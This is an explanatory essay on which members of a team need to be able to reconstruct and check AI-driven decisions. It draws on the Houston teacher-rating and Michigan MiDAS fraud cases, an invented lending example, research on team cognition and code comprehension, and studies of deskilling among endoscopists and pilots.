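# Which members of a team must be able to reconstruct AI-driven decisions

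## What it takes to reconstruct an AI-driven decision

An AI-driven decision is one that an AI system makes, or prepares so fully that people usually accept it. Many decisions that office workers used to make by hand, such as those on loans, benefit claims and job applications, are now AI-driven. Most go unquestioned, but when a customer disputes one or an auditor selects one for review, somebody has to reconstruct it. Reconstructing a decision means working out from the records and one's own knowledge how the system reached it and whether it was right, without relying on the AI's own account. This takes time and training, so few teams can keep every member able to do it, and someone has to choose which members will.

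In the 2010s, two American public bodies had to defend automated decisions in court, and one could reconstruct what its system had done far better than the other. The one in Houston used a statistical model and the one in Michigan used a set of fixed rules. Both systems were old-fashioned by present standards, but reconstructing their decisions was much the same job as reconstructing those of a modern AI.

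### Houston and Michigan

During the 2011–15 school years, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model it licensed from a private company, SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the model in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

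When teachers challenged their scores, nobody in Houston could recompute them. The district did not calculate the scores, audit them or pay anyone else to audit them. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still could not reproduce the results. Even known mistakes were hard to fix because of what the judge called "house-of-cards fragility": correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the scores for the whole district, which might change everyone else's.

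The district argued that it had given teachers a lot of information about the method. In response, the judge cited an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but they could not test their own results because the urine samples no longer existed. The judge let the teachers' procedural claim go forward and rejected their other claims. The district later settled and, according to the union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

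The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, and one of the teachers' experts conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. A system can be informative on average even if no one can check an individual result.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had a cruder system, and its staff could undo many of its decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used software named MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud by following logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. A judge traced the steps in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When an employer's wage report did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. It found fraud by default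 if the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper. It also found fraud if the claimant ticked certain boxes, even if they also indicated that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. Demands for money followed automatically, and then the seizure of tax refunds. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an appeals court later held two agency supervisors immune from the claims against them, but it worked from the same description of the software.

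Staff then reviewed the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 of them, all cases in which the claimant had a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided by itself, and 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had opened and passed to an investigator. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) put the total at about 44,000 reversals.

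Corrections could come late for individuals. The Michigan Supreme Court described one such case in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. When its staff eventually read what he had submitted, they concluded that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement of his class action for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

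The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count, from the spring, of cases in which staff had taken some part. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Another 15% resulted from new information obtained by contacting the claimant. The reviewers therefore had a corrected rule and fuller evidence. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure what the investigators had contributed, since they may have received a different kind of case. It is still striking that so many findings were reversed when a person had handled more than 22,000 of these cases the first time. Staff who made fraud decisions could apply the same logic trees as the software, and anyone who follows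 those rules will reproduce the software's mistakes.

Michigan could do its review because the agency had written the rules (a contractor only coded them), held the claim files, could call claimants and employers, and had the power to cancel a penalty and refund the money. Houston had power over its teachers' contracts, but SAS owned the calculation.

### Three abilities that people confuse

When managers say that someone on the team "understands the system", they may mean any of three things. The person may be able to explain a past decision from the records by showing what information the system had that day, which rules or version it applied, and how these led to the decision. They may be able to check a decision by judging the same case independently and comparing the results. Or they may be able to do the work without the AI, handling new cases from start to finish. Reconstructing a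 decision requires explaining and checking. Checking and doing the work both depend on unaided skill, meaning how well someone does or checks the work when the AI is unavailable.

| Ability | Records | Subject knowledge | System knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a past decision | Inputs as they stood that day, the version and settings of the system, any changes by staff | Enough to see which facts matter | High: what each field and log entry means, and how inputs affect the result | To open every relevant file, including the supplier's |
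| Checking a decision independently | Original evidence, not the AI's summary of it | High: enough to reach one's own conclusion | Low for judging the outcome, higher for checking the calculation | To ask for new evidence and to reverse the result |
| Doing the work without the AI | Written policy and current files, reachable when the system is down | High, with recent practice and reasonable speed | Low | To decide new cases and commit money |

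A person can have one of these abilities without the other. A Houston principal who had sat in on lessons could form a view of a teacher's work without being able to explain any of the score, while an engineer at SAS might have been able to explain the score without being able to assess the teacher's work.

Authority is easy to overlook because job descriptions seem to grant it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), says it is a mistake to assume that reviewers always have real power to overrule the machine. They may hold back because they fear the machine will prove right or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. When Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026),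 in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, treat understanding as only part of accountability, which also requires access to the evidence, authority to decide and an opportunity to respond.

### A lending team and a refused bakery

In an invented example, a regional lender has a team of twelve that handles small-business loans of up to $150,000. The team has a manager, two senior underwriters (who judge credit risk), five loan officers who deal with applicants, a data analyst, a systems specialist, a compliance officer and a complaints handler. Three years ago the lender brought in an AI that reads the application, bank statements, tax returns and credit file, estimates how likely the business is to default, and approves or refuses the loan. It also writes a paragraph of reasons, which a loan officer sends to the applicant. Officers may ask the manager to overrule the AI but rarely do. Both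 senior underwriters assessed loans by hand before the AI came. Three of the five loan officers joined afterwards and have never worked without it.

A bakery applies for an $80,000 loan to buy a second oven. The AI refuses and writes a paragraph explaining that the bakery's cash flow is too weak to cover the repayments. The owner complains, writing that a burst pipe closed the shop for two months and that her insurer paid $12,000 for the lost trade.

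The arithmetic can be done by hand. The bakery cleared $6,000 in each of the ten months it was open and lost $3,000 in each of the two it was closed, which comes to $54,000 for the year. Repayments on its debts, including the new loan, would be $48,000. The lender's written policy requires cash of at least 1.25 times repayments. Without the insurance money, the ratio is 54,000 divided by 48,000, or 1.125. With it, the ratio is 66,000 divided by 48,000, or 1.375, so the bakery meets the requirement only if the lender counts that payment.

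To explain the refusal, someone must find out how the AI classed the $12,000 and which version of the model was running that day. They could then run that version again with the payment counted as trading income and see whether it still refuses. To check the refusal, an underwriter has to read the statements and the insurer's letter and decide whether the payment stands in for normal trade. The two inquiries can reach different conclusions, since the AI may have misread the payment but still been right to refuse if, for example, the bakery never won back its customers after the closure. Doing the work would mean assessing this application and the next thirty without AI.

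### Why a log or a written explanation falls short

The lender logs every decision and stores every paragraph of reasons, but the Michigan litigation shows why these records may not be enough. MiDAS recorded each stage of a case and put the word "batch" beside any stage that the software had changed by itself. In the file of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, "batch" appeared beside the steps that decided and closed her case. Those steps came seconds apart, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. The agency's designated witness reviewed the file and gave the opinion that a human examiner had made the decision. Another witness gave a similar opinion about Patti Jo Cahoo's file without having seen the screen that listed the stages. Both witnesses had official standing and access to the agency's files, and in Mendyk's file, at least, the entries were there to read. The agency also needed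 someone who knew what the entries meant and would question a fraud decision made at that hour.

A log also holds only what its designers chose to record. The notices MiDAS sent included the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid, but no reasons for finding that the claimant had meant to deceive, even though that finding carried the penalty.

An AI's written explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false, as Zhu and colleagues point out. They separate whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people understand it. The paragraph about the bakery's weak cash flow might describe the accounts fairly but omit the one classification that decided the case, and rereading it would not reveal the omission. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a person who can follow a rationale may be unable to produce it unaided when something has gone wrong. They argue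 this and do not measure it, though it will be believable to anyone who has followed a worked solution in mathematics and then struggled to reproduce it.

### Knowledge that sits in a group

No member of the lending team could deal with the bakery's complaint alone, which is normal. Three ideas from research on groups and organizations help describe the situation.

Distributed cognition is the view that a team, with its tools and records, thinks as one system whose abilities differ from those of any member. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) study a whole ship's bridge or airliner cockpit rather than an individual mind. Remembering happens partly in pilots' heads, partly in what they tell each other and partly in the instruments. A new tool can therefore remove a piece of the thinking that nobody had identified. Pilots read the old round airspeed dial mainly by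 the needle's position and seldom thought of the speed as a number. The digital tape that replaced it lacked the features they had relied on. The lending team may have lost something similar if its underwriters used to notice odd payments while typing figures into a spreadsheet.

Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea, first studying it in couples, and described it in an early paper, *Transactive Memory* (1987). People use one another as memory aids, much as they use diaries and address books, so each can specialize and the group remembers more. In the lending team, a loan officer who cannot interpret an insurance payment only needs to know that one of the senior underwriters can. This works only if that belief is true. If the underwriter has forgotten or has left, the officer won't find out until they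 ask.

Organizational redundancy means having more than one person or unit able to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. With two senior underwriters, the lender can still check a refusal when one is on holiday. But a second person doesn't help if the same problem defeats both. Michigan's investigators looked like a second check on MiDAS, but to the extent that they applied its logic trees, they shared its faults. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards.

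### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Lack of practice can disable a whole team in the same way. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mostly about industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. The operator will also need more skill than usual at that moment, since something has probably gone wrong with the process. Calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor has stopped practicing too, and making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

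She points out that unless the computer decides by methods a person can follow, an operator who disagrees with it cannot retrace its steps to find where their reasoning differs. She adds that if the organization installed the computer because it judges better than people do, it is hard to know on what grounds a person should reject one of its judgments.

She wrote about plant operators, who may have only minutes to act, whereas an underwriter can spend a week assessing a bakery. Her points about timing and keeping a feel for the current state of the process therefore matter less for reconstructing a decision than for taking over the work during an outage. Her account of knowledge applies better to office work. She argued that people readily recall what they use often, and that they build working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice is mostly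 forgotten. She reasoned from studies of operators, and later researchers have measured how far office and professional skills fade.

Lin and colleagues ask for less than Bainbridge does. They think a doctor who oversees an AI must still be able to list possible conditions, spot contradictions and recognize when to call for help, but need not be able to diagnose without it. They and Bainbridge disagree about whether people can keep that judgment without regularly doing the task that taught it to them. If Bainbridge is right, the three newer loan officers will not develop it by reading the AI's refusals, however many they read. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The lender's two senior underwriters are now in the same position as those operators. They learned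 to read a set of accounts before the AI arrived, and neither has decided a loan from scratch in three years.

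## Mapping who holds the knowledge now

A manager deciding who should keep the ability to reconstruct decisions first needs to know who has it today. Job titles are a poor guide. The lender's two senior underwriters earned theirs by judging loans by hand, and nobody has tested them since. A team may also be more capable than it looks, because a group sometimes does a job that none of its members could have described in advance. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who co-wrote the paper on distributed cognition, watched this happen on a navy ship.

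### A ship loses its compass

In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, Hutchins, himself a navigator, describes going to sea on a series of ships to study how their crews navigated. One was a helicopter carrier he called the *Palau*. In open water one sailor could track the ship's position alone, but near the shore a team of up to ten fixed it about every three minutes.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a ship's crew works out its position. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look through telescopic sights at three landmarks and read the direction of each from a scale linked to the gyrocompass. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws three lines on the chart, and the ship is somewhere in the small triangle where they cross.

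The gyrocompass makes this easy because it gives directions from true north, as the chart does. But it needs electricity, and *Gyrocompass Error*, a page of navy training material, warns that a single power failure can make it useless. Sailors then turn to the magnetic compass, which must be corrected for two errors, both described in a US Navy guide. Variation arises because the magnetic and geographical poles are in different places, and charts give its size for each area. Deviation comes from nearby iron and changes as the ship turns. The crew looks it up on a card.

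To get one line for the chart without the gyrocompass, somebody has to do this sum:

true bearing = bearing from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation

Suppose a lighthouse is 95° to the right of the bow, the magnetic compass gives a heading of 40°, the deviation is 2° east and the variation 14° east. The true bearing is 95 + 40 + 2 + 14, or 151°. (Westerly corrections are subtracted.) A fix needs three of these sums, which is nine additions if the team does each from scratch. If all three sightings come at the same moment, the last three terms are the same for each, so someone can add them once and pass on the total, and the team needs only five additions.

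The *Palau* lost its gyrocompass to an engineering breakdown while entering harbor. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the navigation team searched rather chaotically for ways to do the calculation and share it out. The team eventually settled into a stable pattern that looked, in retrospect, like the work of a good designer. Members had thought consciously about some of it, but the division of the mental work came from individuals adjusting to whatever seemed to need doing in front of them. They may have come to understand the arrangement, but only after they were already using it.

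This could happen if a sailor who is falling behind gets a half-finished sum from a neighbor instead of the raw numbers, finds it easier, and expects the same next time. After a few rounds, the two might have divided the calculation between them without discussing it. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021) found something similar in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, when pairs of people played a repeated game that they could split up in several ways. The pairs had no means of negotiating a split, but most still ended with an efficient one.

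Hutchins concluded that the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants did. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that Hutchins's facts come from one task on a couple of navy ships and are compatible with ordinary individual thinkers working in an unusual setting. That seems right as far as it goes, but a manager doesn't need to settle the dispute. Shalizi accepts, as little more than common sense, the finding that official job descriptions did not quite match what people did. If that was true in the navy, with its manuals and ranks, a manager should not expect to learn who does what in a lending team from the organization chart or from members' descriptions of the process, and will need to watch them work.

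### What the sailors knew about each other's jobs

The crew's ordinary work had prepared it well for the breakdown. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins studied the same kind of navigation on normal days and found surprisingly high rates of error. But the team caught and corrected virtually all of its errors before they left the bridge, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been.

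Overlapping knowledge is part of the explanation. Novices began by taking bearings and moved on to recording and plotting as they became more skilled, so their careers followed the same path as the information. Whoever received a wrong number had usually done the job that produced it, and could guess what had gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone planned this.

The sailors could also see and hear one another, and many corrections came from people who were just following what went on around them. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that the stations were close together, so senior staff could oversee and help the others. Hutchins called the part of the work that a member can see or overhear their "horizon of observation". AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, explains that the team could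 keep going when one member failed because people knew each other's jobs and could watch them being done.

Even sailors with the knowledge and a clear view sometimes missed errors. A sailor reading a bearing often treated it as three digits to pass on, without picturing the direction, and so let through mistakes he could have recognized. The plotter, who had to turn the digits into a line, noticed them because a bad bearing made the triangle bigger. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the bearing takers the full circle of directions to remind them what the number means. Some ships also appointed an "evaluator", a qualified navigator who did none of the calculation and only watched for errors. This left one fewer person to do the calculation, so the team might make more errors but would catch more of them.

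The lending team's loan officers are in the same position as the bearing takers, or a slightly worse one. They pass on the AI's paragraph of reasons, and their job doesn't require them to understand how the bakery's year went. The three newer officers have never done the work that the paragraph replaces, and no colleague can watch the AI as it reads the bank statements.

### What the crew did not have to learn

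The *Palau* story may be too encouraging. When the gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to find a new way of organizing a calculation, but they already knew how to take a bearing, read a magnetic compass and draw a line on a chart. *How systemic cognition enables epistemic engineering* argues that Hutchins's focus on roles and interaction plays down how people's skills arise, and that he assumes they will make the right choices. A team that already has the necessary skills may work out how to combine them under pressure, but nothing in Hutchins's study suggests that it could also develop a missing skill in the few minutes between two fixes.

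*Batten the Hatches* (2026) asked 16 military mariners how they would respond to cyberattacks on their ships. Their backups for electronic navigation included spare satellite receivers, isolated systems and manual techniques. Five said that if they lost electronic navigation, they would rely on "seaman's eye", the ability to judge a ship's position and movement by looking. Several thought that reliance on electronics had weakened the traditional skills needed for the manual backups. These are opinions from a small group, and the study didn't test how well anyone could still navigate by hand. But they come from people whose training treats manual navigation as an expected contingency, whereas most offices don't prepare staff to work without their AI.

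AI may also reduce the overlap between jobs. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) predicts that language models will let research teams put fewer people on each activity and divide tasks more distinctly among them. It also predicts that established teams will change slowly because they must renegotiate roles and routines, while new teams can build AI into their division of labor from the start. If the same holds in offices, teams formed after AI arrived will have the least overlap and no older way of working to fall back on.

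An AI-assisted team therefore needs to know whether somebody can do each part of the work in a crisis. A detailed plan for who will do what is less important, since people can work out much of that as they go.

### Software that nobody on the team can explain

Software teams have met this problem early because AI now writes so much of their code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team building a product in an entrepreneurship course. They worked fast but got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They hadn't written the reasons down either.

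Storey calls what they had built up cognitive debt, meaning the gap between what a team's members together understand of their system and what they need to understand to run or change it. Other researchers have used the term for what happens in one person's head. Some ignorance in each member is normal, since no developer has ever understood the whole of a large system. It becomes a debt when nobody else on the team has the missing knowledge.

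AI adds to the debt because developers can accept its code without forming any idea of what it does, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves, even badly. When developers ask the AI instead of each other, the team also loses its transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what. People may not notice these losses. Storey cites research in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong.

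The student team is one teacher's anecdote, but *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by working programmers. These accounts describe a lack of understanding that goes unnoticed while the code runs and the tests pass, until somebody has to change the program or deal with a failure. One practitioner wrote that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation if no one understands the system. Another described a growing workload for the small group who still knew how the sensitive parts fitted together.

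Tavantzis and colleagues describe what programmers report, but don't estimate how common it is. Their review provides a good list of things to look for, but it isn't independent support for Storey's idea. Storey co-wrote the review, and many of the articles it covers were responses to a blog post by Storey, although the reviewers left out those that only repeated the post.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who knowingly accept AI-written code they don't understand. The study drew on interviews with 20 people who build AI coding agents, 15 of them at large technology companies, and a survey of 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to ten or twenty thousand, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another compared the AI's code to a landmine that might go off one day,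 but felt there was no choice except to keep going. The paper uses the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up when a team accepts code before anyone can explain it or safely change it, and plans to understand it later. People who build coding agents probably use them more heavily than most, so an ordinary team may have less of this debt.

Managers need different questions to find these two kinds of ignorance. Developers like those Lyu and colleagues interviewed will tell a manager where the gaps are if the manager asks and doesn't punish them for the answer. Storey's students could not have done so, because they had misdiagnosed their own problem, which only an attempt to explain the system exposed.

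Some of the developers saw no need to catch up. They gave faults in AI-written code back to the AI and relied on tests to check the repair. Only 54% of those surveyed rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices in the study. One interviewee went further and proposed keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the program whenever it needs to change, so that nobody has to understand a particular version. That could be a sensible way to maintain software, but it doesn't help a lender answer a complaint. The bakery's owner wants to know why the old version refused her loan, and she can't learn that from a new version that approves it.

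### The truck factor

Programmers measure how widely a team's knowledge is shared by its truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stall the project. If only one developer understands a payment system that the project can't continue without, the truck factor is one. Storey lists a low truck factor among the warning signs of cognitive debt.

One common way to estimate a project's truck factor is to use its history. A program credits each file to the people who wrote most of it, then removes the biggest contributors one by one until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed. The method is easy to run and needs no interviews, but it relies on people understanding what they wrote. People forget, so that was never quite a safe assumption, and AI has made it much weaker. One developer whom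 Lyu and colleagues interviewed had written no code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. If the history credits those lines to the person who submitted them, the method would count this developer among the project's main experts.

The true figure in such a project could be zero. If nobody understood the work to begin with, it can stall without anyone leaving. Counting authors will never give zero, because every file has someone's name on it.

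A better count would start with who can explain the work. Tavantzis and colleagues report one practitioner's proposal for a quarterly audit that finds the files that change most often, identifies which of them an AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Nobody has yet shown that teams who do this have fewer failures, but the audit measures the right thing and is easy to adapt to decisions outside software.

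### Drawing the map

A knowledge map lists the steps in a decision and the people who can do each one unaided. The manager starts from a real case, preferably a disputed one, and writes down every step needed to reconstruct it. Each step should be small enough for one person to do. "Review the refusal" is too big, because it covers both reading a log and judging a business, and a single name beside it would hide the fact that nobody can do both.

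For each step, the manager asks the team whom they would go to. The manager then gives the case file to the people named, and to a few who weren't, and has each of them try the step alone, without the AI's explanation. Comparing who was named with who succeeded is usually the useful part. If it's not practical to try every step, the manager should start with those where being wrong about who can do them would cause the most damage. Finally, the manager marks each step that only one person or no one can do.

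Suppose the lending team does this with the bakery's $80,000 application. The table gives the result.

| Step | Whom colleagues named | Who could do it | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the inputs and model version used that day | Systems specialist, data analyst | Systems specialist | **1** |
| Find how the AI classed the $12,000 insurance payment | Data analyst | Nobody | **0** |
| Rerun that version with the payment counted as trading income | Data analyst | Data analyst | **1** |
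| Pick out unusual payments in the bank statements | Both senior underwriters | Both senior underwriters, one long-serving loan officer | 3 |
| Compare cash with repayments and apply the 1.25 rule | Both senior underwriters, manager | Both senior underwriters, manager, data analyst, both long-serving loan officers | 6 |
| Judge whether the payment stands in for normal trade | Both senior underwriters | One senior underwriter | **1** |
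| Reverse the refusal | Manager | Manager | **1** |

In the exercise, one of the team's two senior underwriters, who was three years out of practice, could not decide what to make of the insurer's letter. The team would probably have said beforehand that both underwriters could deal with the complaint. Both can do the arithmetic, as can four other people. A loan officer whom nobody had named spotted the insurance payment as quickly as the underwriters did. She had spent years talking to shopkeepers before the team started using the AI.

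Every step is necessary, so the truck factor for this decision is the smallest number in the last column. That number is zero, so the team can't fully reconstruct the refusal even with all twelve people present. The log records how the AI classed the payment, but as a code whose meaning the supplier never explained. The data analyst can still learn something by rerunning the old version with the payment counted as income. If it approves the loan, the AI can't have counted the payment that way the first time. If it still refuses, the analyst learns less, because the AI may have counted the payment correctly and refused for another reason.

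Once the supplier explains the code to the analyst, the truck factor rises to one. Five of the seven steps would then each depend on a single person, and losing any one of the systems specialist, the data analyst, the manager or the one underwriter would stop the work. A single figure for the whole team would hide these dependencies and how much longer some gaps take to close than others. The lender can name a deputy for the manager in a day and write down how to find an old model version in perhaps a week. Teaching someone to judge a business from its accounts will take much longer.

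With little extra work, the manager can also record on the map who would notice if someone did each step wrong. On the *Palau*, it was usually the next person in line, who had once done the same job. Dividing the steps between two people gives no protection if neither can recognize the other's mistakes. At the lender, the systems specialist could retrieve the wrong model version and the analyst would rerun it without knowing.

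It also helps to write down why the team works as it does while somebody still remembers. Storey treats missing reasons as a separate kind of debt, "intent debt", and warns that they can be difficult or impossible to recover later. The 1.25 rule is in the lender's policy, and six people can apply it. But if none of them knows whether its author meant insurance payments to count as cash, the underwriter who judges the bakery's case is partly making new policy.

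A map goes out of date when people leave or change jobs, and sometimes even when everyone stays in the same role. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that a supplier's update could change how their system behaved when they had changed nothing themselves. The analyst who could explain the last version of the lending model may not be able to explain the new one, so the manager should repeat at least the mapping steps that involve the AI after each update. The steps that depend on human judgment need repeating too, because people can lose a skill while the map still lists them as having it.

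## How fast unaided skill fades when AI does the work

A manager who has recorded what each team member knows also needs to know how soon that record will be out of date. There is little direct evidence of how fast loan officers or claims assessors lose their skills when AI does the work. The closest measurements come from doctors, programmers, pilots and people solving problems online, and most of these measurements cover only minutes or months.

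When AI does the work, people can lose a skill they once had, which may be what happened to the senior underwriter who could not decide what to make of the insurer's letter. People can also never learn the skill, because the AI was already doing the work when they arrived. The lender's three newer loan officers are in that position.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the camera's images and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

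Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided procedures from before and after its introduction. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months or so before, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures in the three months after. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

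That would be a fast loss for people with so much practice, but their workload also changed midway through the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which gave the centers room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

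In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. They see this as a sign that the doctors had become worse, and suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may overstate the AI's benefit if using it has weakened those doctors. But the rate would also have fallen if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, so it can't settle whether the doctors became worse.

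Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian one that found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it.

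| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the second measurement | On AI-free days, while the doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, measured by eye |
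| Time between the measurements | A few months | About 10 months for the experienced doctors, 17 for the others |
| Change in the unaided rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues favor an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have grown used to having help. The Norwegian doctors had no AI in the last phase, so any such effect could have worn off. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is the cause, much of what the Polish doctors lost was effort, which may return quickly. It would still be a problem for the lender, because its AI runs every working day and an underwriter who checks a refusal by hand is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

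The choice of measure could also matter, because the Norwegian study ignored polyps under 5 mm and this kind of AI helps mainly with small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which the gain from AI was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. If doctors stop looking as hard for whatever the AI usually catches, some of the loss would be in growths that the Norwegian study didn't count. The Polish data fit this idea, since the average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, but there were too few of them for the comparison to prove much.

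"No significant loss" also doesn't rule out a real loss. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. A fall of six percentage points therefore looks unlikely for these doctors, but a fall of four or five is still possible.

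The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and all of them had gained months of ordinary practice in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, has the same problem. It found that unaided detection did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues reply that doctors can learn a good deal in three years, with or without AI.

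Separating these effects would require a comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without AI, which neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had. The doctors in both studies also kept practicing, since the AI put marks on a screen but they still had to steer the camera and look at the bowel. The lender's underwriters have not decided a loan from scratch in three years, and colonoscopy studies can't show how a break like that affects skill.

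Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026, but relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost unaided skill and treats it as a signal worth testing further. That seems about right. Even veterans could noticeably lose skill within three months, and a manager should take that possibility seriously without treating the drop from 28.4% to 22.4% as the normal rate of decline.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

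Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists, and their experience suggests that some parts of a skill last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Inside Science, the experimenters turned off the autopilot, then the flight director, which tells pilots where to steer, and finally everything. They recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

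The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but with the automation off, they had more trouble remembering where they were, where they were going and where they should have been. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work", and that the problems with it were the worrying ones.

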